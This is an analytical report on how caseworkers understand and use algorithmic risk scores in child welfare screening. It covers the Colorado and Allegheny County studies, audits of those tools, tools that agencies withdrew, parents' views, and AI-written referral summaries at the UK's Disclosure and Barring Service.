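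In one case, a child had suffered an injury in an altercation with the mother, and the family had several criminal justice priors. A caseworker said the team would send the report for investigation regardless of the score. The caseworker added that without the priors the score "would be a 1", because the tool did not take the injury into account. The caseworker was right about the injury, but the tool did not use criminal records either, so the priors could not have raised the score.

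| What caseworkers supposed | Were they right? | What could have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| The score ignored a child's current injury | Yes | A sentence on the screen saying that the model doesn't use the current allegation |
| Parents' criminal records raised the score | No | A list of the records the model doesn't use |
| Alcohol abuse alleged in the current report raised the score | No, though earlier reports about alcohol might have | Feature contributions with links to the earlier reports |
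| The score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, not the stepparent the child was staying with | Possibly | Feature contributions that identify the person |
| A child's death in the family would have to produce a high score | Unclear | Feature contributions for that family |

Feature contributions are most useful for finding out which of the model's inputs mattered, and less useful for correcting a caseworker who thinks the model uses information it doesn't. Sibyl, the prototype tested in Colorado, showed the ten largest contributions by default. A caseworker who didn't see a father's conviction among them could reasonably assume that the model had considered it but that it contributed too little to be shown. A permanent note about what the model leaves out would be simpler and would correct this mistake more reliably.

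Some objections were about the family, and no explanation of the model could have settled them. One team screened out a report with a score of 19 because the problems were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. In a possible neglect case that also scored 19, a caseworker pointed out that the child had soap, did not seem malnourished and had eventually made it home from school. A list of factors might have confirmed that these scores came from old reports, but each team would still have had to decide how much those reports mattered.

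Eiermann and colleagues describe the teams as "rationalizing" their disagreements with the score, which makes the reasons sound like excuses. Some probably were, but others were sensible. Teams justified four decisions to screen out by noting that the family already had a social worker or a referral to a substance abuse counselor. State rules allowed them to deal with new concerns in an assessment already under way, so a second assessment might have added nothing. The transcripts don't show what later happened to the children, so nobody can tell which scores the teams were wrong to dismiss.

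A list of factors could also make scores easier to dismiss. A team that wants to dismiss a score of 19 will find a reason more quickly if it sees ten factors than if it sees only the score.

### Two decisions that changed

The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the decision. In the first, the team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, one caseworker returned to the child's lacerations, which may or may not have been scratches. In the second, the team had planned to screen out a report of sexual abuse because the child already had another open referral. The score was 20, and a caseworker said they no longer felt comfortable with the plan. The team alerted the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed combining the two into one investigation.

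In both cases, the score prompted the team to look again at the allegation, which the model hadn't used. Grimon and Mills suggest that scores had a similar effect on attention in Larimer County, although two cases are very little evidence. Both changes were toward more intervention, and the researchers report no case in which a low score persuaded a team to drop a planned investigation.

Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to screen in reports with higher scores, and found no association. The coefficient was −0.02 per point in log-odds (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). They take this as confirmation that scores rarely led teams to reconsider.

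The regression is weaker evidence for this than the transcripts. Its margin of error is wide, so with a score ten points higher, the odds of an investigation could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher. An association also wouldn't have shown that scores influenced anyone, because the team and the model both used the family's child protection history. Teams that gave that history much weight should have made decisions that tracked the scores even without seeing them. The lack of any visible association suggests that the current allegation mattered more to the teams than the history did, or that the sample was too small to show one.

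### How Allegheny's staff learned about their tool

For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) interviewed nine hotline screeners and four supervisors in Allegheny County, where staff had used the tool for about five years. The researchers also watched most of them at work, but saw the tool used in only seven screening recommendations and 14 decisions by supervisors. Most staff knew very little about how the tool worked, and one screener asked the interviewer to explain it.

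Staff knew little about the model partly because the county chose not to tell them more. It published detailed documents about the model but worried that staff who understood it would adjust what they entered to get the score they wanted. Keeping staff uninformed did not remove that risk. One worker correctly believed that allegation categories affected the score and was wary of entering too many if they would raise it unfairly.

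Staff found other ways to learn about the scores. They bet on what scores would be and discussed surprising ones with colleagues at nearby desks. Some ran the tool twice, with and without a particular relative, to see how much that person changed the score. This is an informal version of the check that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

Kawakami and colleagues compared the workers' theories with the published model. The workers were right that repeated reports and younger children tended to raise scores. They also thought that more people on a report meant a higher score, which was true for parents and alleged perpetrators, but additional children lowered the score. Some still believed that the model used welfare records, which the county had removed in November 2018. Families on benefits may still have scored higher because of other records associated with poverty, so experience alone would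 not have corrected this belief.

One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score. The screener then added allegations of neglect and caregiver substance abuse to a case that had begun as truancy, reran the tool, and saw the score rise. The belief would have been correct in Douglas County, but Allegheny's model had included broad allegation categories since 2018. Staff who move between counties could easily bring beliefs about the score that are wrong in the new county.

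A list of feature contributions would have corrected several of these theories and shown how much each factor mattered, which staff could only guess. It would also have helped the supervisor who reran a case and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, because comparing the lists from the two runs could have shown whether a record had changed. Some staff concluded from such episodes that the tool was unreliable. One screener asked only for the top three influences on a score, which would make the tool feel more collaborative and less like an order.

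### Agreeing without being persuaded

Allegheny's staff sometimes followed a score because they thought management expected it. They knew of monthly meetings at which an analytics team discussed how often staff overrode the high-risk default. Nobody had given them a limit on overrides, but some believed they had exceeded one in certain months. Some said they occasionally agreed with the tool against their own judgment.

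Overriding the default also took more work. Supervisors had to write down their reasons, which the tool's designers hoped would encourage reflection and provide feedback on mistaken scores. Staff found this tedious. They didn't always get a reply, and the replies often explained why the score was right, so some stopped giving feedback. They thought they disagreed with the tool less than they used to, partly because they had given up on changing it. An agency that looked only at its falling override rate could easily mistake this for growing trust.

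Investigators complained to one supervisor about being sent to low-risk families. The supervisor struggled to answer them because investigators never saw the score. A short list of the factors behind the score would have given the supervisor something to tell them. But it wouldn't have removed the pressure on screeners to agree with the score, since a screener can understand why a score is wrong and still worry about the monthly count.

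Staff did not always accurately describe how much the score influenced them. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. During the observations, the same screener switched from screening a report out to screening it in after seeing a high score, and explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score wasn't high enough to trigger the mandatory label.

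Interviews are therefore good evidence of what caseworkers believe about a model, but not of how much it influences them. Transcripts are better evidence of influence because they show what a team said before and after it saw the score, but they miss anything people keep to themselves. The Douglas County teams also knew that researchers would study the recordings, which may have made them more eager to sound independent.

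### Safety this week and removal in two years

Some of Allegheny's staff objected to the prediction target. County officials had hoped that a two-year forecast of removal would complement the screeners' focus on immediate danger. Some staff were open to that, but nobody had shown them how to combine the two. Others thought that long-term risk should not influence a screening decision.

One screener pointed out that the agency's involvement itself raises the risk of removal, since only the agency can remove a child. Another said that many children enter foster care because of conflict with their parents, not abuse.

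The disagreement over the target also makes it hard to say whether the tool or the staff performed better. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues compared actual decisions with a hypothetical rule that screened in every report scoring 15 or more. Measured against later removals and repeat reports, the rule was right 51.0 percent of the time and the staff 46.5 percent. But the model was trained to predict these outcomes, while the screeners were looking for signs such as an empty fridge or a child left alone.

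All four supervisors and some screeners consulted the score when they were unsure, and one screener relied on it more when in a hurry. Another found it helpful for reports of dirty homes, where personal values could distort the assessment. As in Douglas County, staff struggled with middle scores and tended to disregard them, so the score was often least helpful in uncertain cases.

### How staff say they adjust for bias

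Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues used the same 13 interviews to ask why staff decisions had a smaller racial gap than the tool's scores. Under the hypothetical rule, the county would have screened in 71 percent of Black children and 51 percent of white children, a gap of 20 percentage points. The gap in staff decisions was nine points. The rule's cutoff of 15 produced one of the largest gaps of any cutoff the researchers tried, but the staff's gap was smaller than the rule's at every cutoff from 10 up.

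Staff said they considered the whole report and discounted scores that seemed to come from a family's contact with public services. One screener wanted to screen out a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody and an investigation would achieve nothing. If Black families have more contact with those services, such adjustments can narrow a racial gap without anyone thinking about race. One supervisor described the narrower gap as an unintended outcome.

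Five other screeners said they considered race to allow for bias in who gets reported. One described a white teenager who needed nine root canals and had missed years of dental appointments. The screener believed the teenager's race was why the dentist hadn't reported him.

These accounts are plausible, but they are weak evidence of what caused the gap. The decisions date from 2016 to 2018, and the interviews took place in July 2021, after the county had changed the model. Four of the nine screeners had been in the job for three years or less, so they probably made none of those decisions. The researchers also showed statistics on the gap to staff before asking about it, which invited them to find reasons for it.

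A smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because the researchers could not separate unjustified differences from differences in children's need for help. If screeners saw feature contributions, they would know how much of a score came from, say, a parent's mental health records, and would no longer have to guess how much to discount. But they might also discount records that do predict harm to the child.

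### Other agencies

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) reports on two years of fieldwork at an agency where caseworkers themselves collected information about families and entered it into algorithmic tools. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes these caseworkers as relying heavily on the tools for high-stakes decisions. A Douglas County team could ignore a score, but these tools were part of the caseworkers' daily work. When the tools disrupted that work, caseworkers had to fix the problems, which Saxena and Guha call "repair work".

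One simple tool at the agency led to better outcomes for families. It supported caseworkers' own decisions within a trauma-informed approach, which takes account of how past trauma affects people. But the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly, so the tool's simplicity doesn't fully explain the better outcomes.

In a small study of children's services, Snow (2020) found that more than a third of practitioners ignored their tool and very few deferred to it. This pattern is closer to the one in Douglas County than to the one at the agency Saxena and Guha studied.

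*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) reports on 26 interviews, seven observations and 11 focus groups at two county agencies. Supervisors in particular valued the score, which they opened during team meetings, as extra information and a source of accountability. Practitioners complained that it didn't match the report or the legal criteria and was hard to understand and explain. *Implementing Algorithmic Decision-Making Tools in Child Welfare Systems* (Gibbs, Loper and colleagues, 2024), apparently a fuller account of the same project, adds that people's views of the tool depended partly on their role and on communication within the agency. An agency that asked only its supervisors about the tool would probably get too favorable a picture.

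The two agencies are unnamed, but like the Colorado counties, they used team screening and were taking part in research. The case study may therefore include some of the same teams, and if so, it is not independent confirmation.

### Before or after the discussion

The Douglas County transcripts seem hard to reconcile with the Larimer County trial, where access to a similar score appears to have reduced hospital visits for injuries. A difference in when teams saw the score might explain this.

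| County | When staff saw the score | What they knew about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Larimer | After someone read the allegation aloud, before the team deliberated | The inputs and the prediction target |
| Douglas | After an initial discussion and assessment | Three hours of training, but some were unsure which records counted |
| Allegheny | Screeners, around the time of their recommendation; supervisors, before the final decision | Little beyond how to run the tool |

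In Larimer County, the team saw the score early enough for it to affect what they discussed. If a high score already summarized the family's history, the team could spend more time on the allegation. In Douglas County, the team saw the score after most of the discussion, so a surprising score contradicted a view that people had already defended to their colleagues. People can become attached to their first answer, as in the student dropout experiment.

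Nobody has tested this explanation, and there are several others. Larimer's staff had helped design their tool and knew what went into it, whereas some of Douglas's staff did not. The counties also differ in their families and caseworkers. The Larimer trial lasted 17 months, while the Douglas recordings captured teams that had just started using a score.

The Douglas and Larimer County results may not differ. In Larimer County, too, teams that could see the score investigated no more of the high-scoring children than teams that could not. The benefit there showed up in hospital records, which the Douglas transcripts don't include. With only 207 reports, the Douglas study would almost certainly have missed an effect that was barely detectable among thousands of children.

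Evidence from another county in the western United States makes the newness of Douglas's tool a less likely explanation. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county where a technical limitation meant that only morning teams could see the score. They found small effects, mainly fewer investigations of low-risk reports, and these faded even as teams consulted the score more often. If that pattern is typical, the Douglas recordings should date from the period when the score influenced teams most. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish morning from afternoon meetings held before the tool was introduced. Vaithianathan also led the group that built the Colorado tools.

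A county could test the effect of timing by randomly assigning reports so that the team opens the score either before or after its discussion. Douglas County tried both orders in its four-week trial, but one after the other, so practice could also explain any difference. A new trial could add a list of factors to half the reports in each group. The team might use the list to find records worth checking if it sees the list early, but once it has made up its mind, it might mostly look there for reasons to dismiss the score.

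## Public documentation, audits and withdrawn tools

Allegheny County publishes far more about its tool than it shows on its caseworkers' screens. Outsiders have used that material to find problems that a list of the factors behind a score would not have revealed. The material has been less useful to families, who cannot learn their own scores.

### What Allegheny County published

| Date | Document | Subject |
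|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Methodology report, ethical review and the county's reply | How the first version worked, and whether the county should use it |
| January 2018 | Process evaluation by the consulting firm Hornby Zeller Associates | How staff experienced the tool's introduction |
| April 2019 | Impact evaluation by Stanford University, and the second version's methodology | Effects on investigations, and the model's features |
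| 2024 | Second Stanford evaluation | Investigation decisions and what later happened to the children |

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS) put the cost of the first version at $1.19 million in its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). About a third of that paid for the first two evaluations. Allegheny County DHS (2024) later published an overview of the third evaluation.

The ethical review, by the philosopher Tim Dare and the social work scholar Eileen Gambrill, appears in Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017). They argued that the county should compare the tool's errors with those its staff made without it. They accepted that the data might reflect racial bias, and compared this to police stopping young Black men because other officers had stopped them before. They thought child protection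 was different because a high score leads to a visit intended to find out the family's real situation and to help, but parents who have been through such visits dispute that premise.

Dare and Gambrill called the tool ethically appropriate "subject to the recommendations in this report", which included staff training, continued monitoring, effective services and enough money to provide them. An older page on the county's website gives their conclusion without these conditions.

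The county also corrected its figure for how well the first model predicted removals, which had been too high because of technical problems with how the developers split the data. The corrected figure, 70 percent, is the share of pairs of children that the model ranks in the right order. The county gives this figure in answer to "How accurate is the AFST?", so a reader could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the tool is right about seven children in ten.

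Publishing a warning didn't ensure that anyone acted on it. In the process evaluation, nearly three quarters of screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another 11 percent said they often did. The county said it had corrected two early technical problems in November 2016, but the fault that gave most reports a wrong score continued until February 2019, more than a year after the evaluation came out. Some of the screeners' doubts had other causes, such as the tool's inability to account for a family's improvement. Still, so many screeners doubted the scores that it would have been worth comparing the model's inputs with the original records.

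In the same evaluation, 94 percent of screeners said they understood what the score predicted, and 89 percent said they understood the data behind it. The percentages suggest that only about 18 people answered. When Kawakami and colleagues interviewed staff in 2021, most knew very little about how the tool worked. Staff and the model had both changed by then, but an agency shouldn't rely on people's own ratings of how well they understand a model.

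### The ACLU audit

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked the county for data and documents and analyzed them with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit that does statistical work on human rights. Gerchick, Jegede and colleagues summarized the results about two years after the request. They used records from 2010 to 2014, before the tool existed, to calculate the scores families would have received. Their results therefore describe what the design could have done, not what happened to families after 2016.

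"The Devil is in the Details", an audit of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, examines the rule that gives a report the score of its highest-scoring child. Under that rule, the tool would have labeled about a third of Black households high-risk, compared with 20 percent of other households. The rule raised scores for families of all races, but Black households received the highest scores more often.

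The rule gives larger families more chances to reach the threshold. About 15 percent of children score 18 or more. If siblings' scores were independent, a household with three children would have a 39 percent chance of including at least one child with such a score. The real chance is lower because siblings share many of the same records.

One reason to use the highest score is that an investigator visits the whole household, and a sibling may be the child in danger. But the county could show a score for each child, as Larimer County does. A list of feature contributions would not have revealed this problem, because it would explain the highest score without showing how the rule affects large families.

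The auditors also objected to features that record whether someone has ever been in the county jail or used the county's publicly funded behavioral health program. They found that these features could have widened the racial gap in investigations compared with a model without them. They say that other designs could have been less discriminatory without meaningfully reducing accuracy, even as the developers measured it. But the developers' measure is based on removals, so it can't be used to tell which design best identifies children who come to harm.

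Gerchick and colleagues say these features mark families forever. Answering a similar question, the county says a score isn't permanent, because the underlying data change. State rules, for example, require the county to delete unsubstantiated reports after a year and 120 days. Both claims can be true, because a family's score can fall as old reports are deleted, but a feature that records whether someone has ever been in jail can't change back from yes to no.

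### Press reports and the Justice Department

In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on how the tool affected racial disparities, drawing on research from Carnegie Mellon University. The county replied on May 9 that several points were inaccurate. Its older web page also links to a response by the Carnegie Mellon researchers, which the county describes as addressing the report's inaccuracies about their work. The accounts differ partly because the score alone would have produced a wider racial gap than the staff's decisions did, so the tool looks worse when judged by its scores than by what staff did with them.

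The county had also objected to Virginia Eubanks's account of the tool in 2018, saying that it had invited her into the agency but her piece contained "numerous inaccuracies". Gerchick and colleagues say they sent a draft of their audit to the county and the tool's designers and received no response. That was a missed opportunity, because the county was better placed than anyone to test the alternative designs on recent data.

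The Associated Press reported in January 2023 that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities. HRDAG (2023) describes a concern that the tool was "forever flagging" disabled parents and disproportionately removing their children. The tool can influence which families the county investigates, but it doesn't remove children itself. Records of publicly funded behavioral health care can act as indicators of disability in the model. A parent who pays privately for the same treatment has no such record, so the model may treat two people with the same condition differently because of their income.

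HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* is a less reliable guide to the findings. The title says the analysis confirmed bias, but the text says only that the tool could be discriminating against disabled parents. The text also lists race among the model's inputs. The county denies this but acknowledges that other inputs, such as criminal justice history, are correlated with race.

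The Justice Department doesn't appear to have announced a finding or a settlement. HRDAG's account, which cites work from as late as November 2024, mentions neither. The inquiry shows that federal lawyers took the complaint seriously, but without a finding it doesn't show that the county broke the law.

### Can a family learn its score?

In 2019 only screeners and their supervisors could see a score, not investigators or the courts. The county said it was considering changing this policy, but its older web page still says that the score "is not shared beyond call screening". Gerchick and colleagues write that families cannot find out how the tool scored them or how it affected the decision to investigate, and that many don't know the county uses it. A family's lawyer would have to get the score from the agency.

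The county keeps old scores for quality control and evaluation, so withholding them is a choice. Dare and Gambrill wanted only trained staff who needed the scores to see them, because of the risk of stigma. People labeled high-risk may suffer for something they never go on to do, and the label may even make harm more likely.

That is a good reason to keep a score from a school or a neighbor, but a poor reason to keep it from the mother. A stronger objection is that explaining the score could reveal a former partner's jail or health records. An agency could partly address this by telling the mother which of her own records it used and withholding the rest.

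Families should be told about their scores mainly because they may be able to spot mistakes. Gerchick and colleagues point out that government databases contain many errors, and Allegheny's software fault shows that even correct records can produce wrong scores. A mother may be the only person who knows that a jail record belongs to someone else with the same name, but the county's public information can't help her discover that kind of error. The county reports, for example, that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who didn't receive them. A mother who gets food aid can't tell from this whether the aid lowered her own family's score.

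A judge who used the score to decide whether to remove a child would be relying on a prediction of what courts do. The county defends removal as a prediction target partly because a judge decides on it after hearing lawyers for every side. That defense would be weaker if judges saw the scores, because a high score could help cause the removal it predicted. A reasonable compromise would let the family's lawyer see and correct the records behind a score, without the court treating the score as evidence about the parents.

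### A proprietary tool in Illinois

Illinois used a tool called Eckerd Rapid Safety Feedback to identify children under investigation who were at risk of death or serious injury within two years. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, supplied the tool. The formula was proprietary, so neither caseworkers nor the public could inspect how it weighed a family's records.

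In December 2017 the *Chicago Tribune* reported that the tool had given more than 4,100 children at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury. The figure was 100 percent for 369 of them, all under nine. Children also died in cases where the tool had given little warning. The state's child welfare director ended the program because the tool wasn't predicting the bad cases.

Chor and colleagues present Illinois as a cautionary example of a black box that led to harmful results. The secrecy made it harder for outsiders to find out why the tool was wrong, but detecting its errors didn't require the formula. If a tool gives 369 children a 100 percent chance of serious harm and most of them are unharmed two years later, the percentages are wrong. The state could have tested the tool on older cases before showing caseworkers any alerts.

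Listing the factors behind these alerts could have made them more persuasive. A caseworker who saw "100 percent" beside a young mother's age and two earlier reports might have found the reasons plausible, since both are familiar risk factors. She could not have learned from the list how many children with the same factors came to serious harm.

### Tools dropped in Oregon, England and Denmark

In 2018, Oregon's hotline began using a model inspired by Allegheny's. In May 2022, the state told staff they would stop using it at the end of June. The Associated Press reported that the aim was to reduce disparities in which families the state investigated. A spokesman also said the tool would not work with the state's new screening process, and declined to give details about the disparities. The announcement came weeks after the press report on Allegheny, but the state did not cite that report as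 a reason. Staff moved to the Structured Decision Making checklist, which is readable but, like Washington's, may not measure the right things.

The London borough of Hackney tried a commercial system that combined data from several public services to identify families who might need early help. The council ended the project in 2019 because it had not produced the expected benefits, and cited problems with data quality. This failure differed from the one in Illinois, where the state had seen the predictions fail. With incomplete records, even a good model would have missed families, and an explanation of its scores would have described only those records.

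What Works for Children's Social Care, an English research center, tested whether such models could predict outcomes for children in four council areas. It set a standard for success in advance, built 32 models, and reported in 2020 that none met the standard. On average, the models missed four out of five children at risk, and six out of ten children they flagged were not at risk. The researchers tested the models only on past cases, so no council had a tool to withdraw. This was cheaper and safer than discovering the problems after deployment, as Illinois did.

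The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned to combine records on unemployment, mental illness, missed dental appointments and other matters to find vulnerable children early. It never got the legal permission it needed to do this without parents' consent. Gladsaxe had published enough about the model for people to understand what it would do, and many strongly objected to it. In late 2018, someone stole a municipal computer holding data on about 20,000 residents, which further damaged trust.

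None of these agencies said it stopped because caseworkers' screens lacked explanations. Better explanations might have exposed some problems sooner, but they would not have supplied the missing records in Hackney or legal permission in Gladsaxe.

### What parents and advocates want explained

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports on seven online workshops with 35 people who had experience of the American child welfare system. Fourteen described themselves as affected parents, 20 had worked or studied in child social work, and some belonged to both groups. Earlier researchers had asked similar people how an agency should design its model, but this team also asked whether agencies should use such models at all.

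Of the 32 people who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. The researchers recruited many of the parents through an organization that trains parent advocates, so these figures don't represent parents in general. They show that people who know the system well can reject prediction for reasons that a better screen wouldn't address.

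Some parents saw investigation as punishment. They described workers searching cupboards and undressing children, and said this had happened to them or happened regularly to people they worked with. Dare and Gambrill's defense of a tool built on biased data assumes that the visit is meant to help. If the visit itself does harm, a family that gets a high score because of biased records is harmed even when the investigator finds nothing wrong.

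Several participants thought the data reflected the agency more than the parents. One, who ran a private agency and had been in foster care, argued that six past cases meant six occasions when the system had failed to help. A screen might show the same history as "six prior cases: raises risk". Both readings fit the record, and a caseworker can't tell from the feature contribution which is right.

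Participants wanted agencies to use data to examine caseworkers, foster homes, services and the people who make reports. If agencies kept scoring families, participants wanted the models to include this information along with families' strengths. They also asked for regular checks for racial bias, strict limits on reusing data, and for affected families to have a say in decisions about the technology. Many opposed using zip codes and demographics, because living in a poor neighborhood doesn't make someone a bad parent.

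Few of these requests concern how a model reached one family's score, but the workshops didn't ask about that directly, so this doesn't show that parents don't care. One mother said that parents already have to fight the agency and "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". She would presumably want to know what score it had given her. Other participants suggested using data to help parents disprove false claims by an agency, or to learn from families who had successfully challenged one. An explanation written for caseworkers would be of little help with either.

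Participants disagreed about less coercive uses of predictions. Some liked using them to offer childcare, housing or money. Others feared that these offers would bring more surveillance, because parents who ask for help may end up under investigation. When an administrator suggested replacing "high risk" with "high need", some participants said they would be uncomfortable with any label from a model. Clearer explanations of scores would not satisfy those who objected to scoring families at all, and who wanted agencies to give money directly to families instead of spending it on predictive tools, or wanted to abolish the child welfare system.

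### AI-written summaries at the Disclosure and Barring Service

The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service (DBS) decides whether to bar people from working with children or vulnerable adults. Like hotline screeners, its caseworkers start by sorting incoming reports of possible harm. They now receive an AI-written summary of the evidence with each referral that arrives through the online portal. The summary doesn't contain a risk score, and staff still make the decisions.

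The DBS published a transparency record for the tool in mid-October 2026, as UK government rules require. *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the record at length. An OpenAI model with downloadable weights writes the text, an Nvidia model describes images, and an Amazon model searches for relevant passages. Each point in the summary cites its source document.

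The record also puts the scale of use at about 16 caseworkers and roughly 1,200 cases a month, or three or four cases per person each working day. The DBS tested the tool first on invented data, then on 15 redacted training cases of up to 60 pages each, and finally on about 140 real cases. The record lists over-reliance and inaccurate or incomplete summaries as risks. The safeguards include training, sample checks and a requirement that staff review the source material.

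The public knows less about many similar tools. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses AI to summarize asylum interviews. According to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), the tool isn't on the public register, and 45 of the 203 summaries the ministry checked had failed. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* adds that the error rate was higher than in the pilot, and that experts checked only 0.3 percent of the summaries produced between April and July. The DBS uses different models for a different task, so its error rate could be much lower or higher.

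The most important missing information is an accuracy figure, which the DBS has not published. The number of test cases can't replace it, because even if the 140 real cases had produced no serious omissions, the true rate of such omissions could still be about 2 percent, or some 25 cases a month.

Omissions are the hardest errors to catch. Suppose an 80-page referral about a teaching assistant includes, on page 63, a former employer's note about a similar allegation. If the search misses that page, the summary can still be accurate about everything else, and every citation can lead to the right document. The automated checks test whether the summary follows from the passages the search found. As Illingworth points out, they don't test whether the search found the right ones.

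A caseworker needs to know whether a summary of a file is true and what it leaves out, and a list of feature contributions would not show this. Feature contributions have to add up to a total, so anyone with the full list can tell if something is missing, but a summary has no total to check against. Although a feature-importance method could estimate which words in the file influenced the summary, someone would still have to read the file to check the summary for errors and omissions.

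False statements and omissions also have different consequences. Before the DBS bars someone, it sends them the information it is relying on and gives them eight weeks to respond, which is much more than a family in Allegheny County gets. The person can therefore challenge a false statement. But if an omission leads staff to close a case at the first stage, the person referred has no reason to complain, and whoever made the referral may never learn what the summary left out.

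The DBS requires staff to review the source material, and a summary can help them navigate a long file. Illingworth therefore goes too far in arguing that putting a summary at the top of a file amounts to deciding that reading the pages isn't worth a person's time. But the tool may save little time if staff read everything, and skipping pages removes the main safeguard against omissions.

The DBS could measure omissions directly. According to DBS guidance, staff at the first stage look for evidence that the person has engaged in relevant conduct or presents a risk of harm, and that they have worked, are working or might in future work with children or vulnerable adults. Experienced staff could list the facts that bear on these points in a random sample of files, then count how many the summaries left out. They would need to read the files before the summaries, because someone who has seen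 a summary may look mainly for the facts it mentions.
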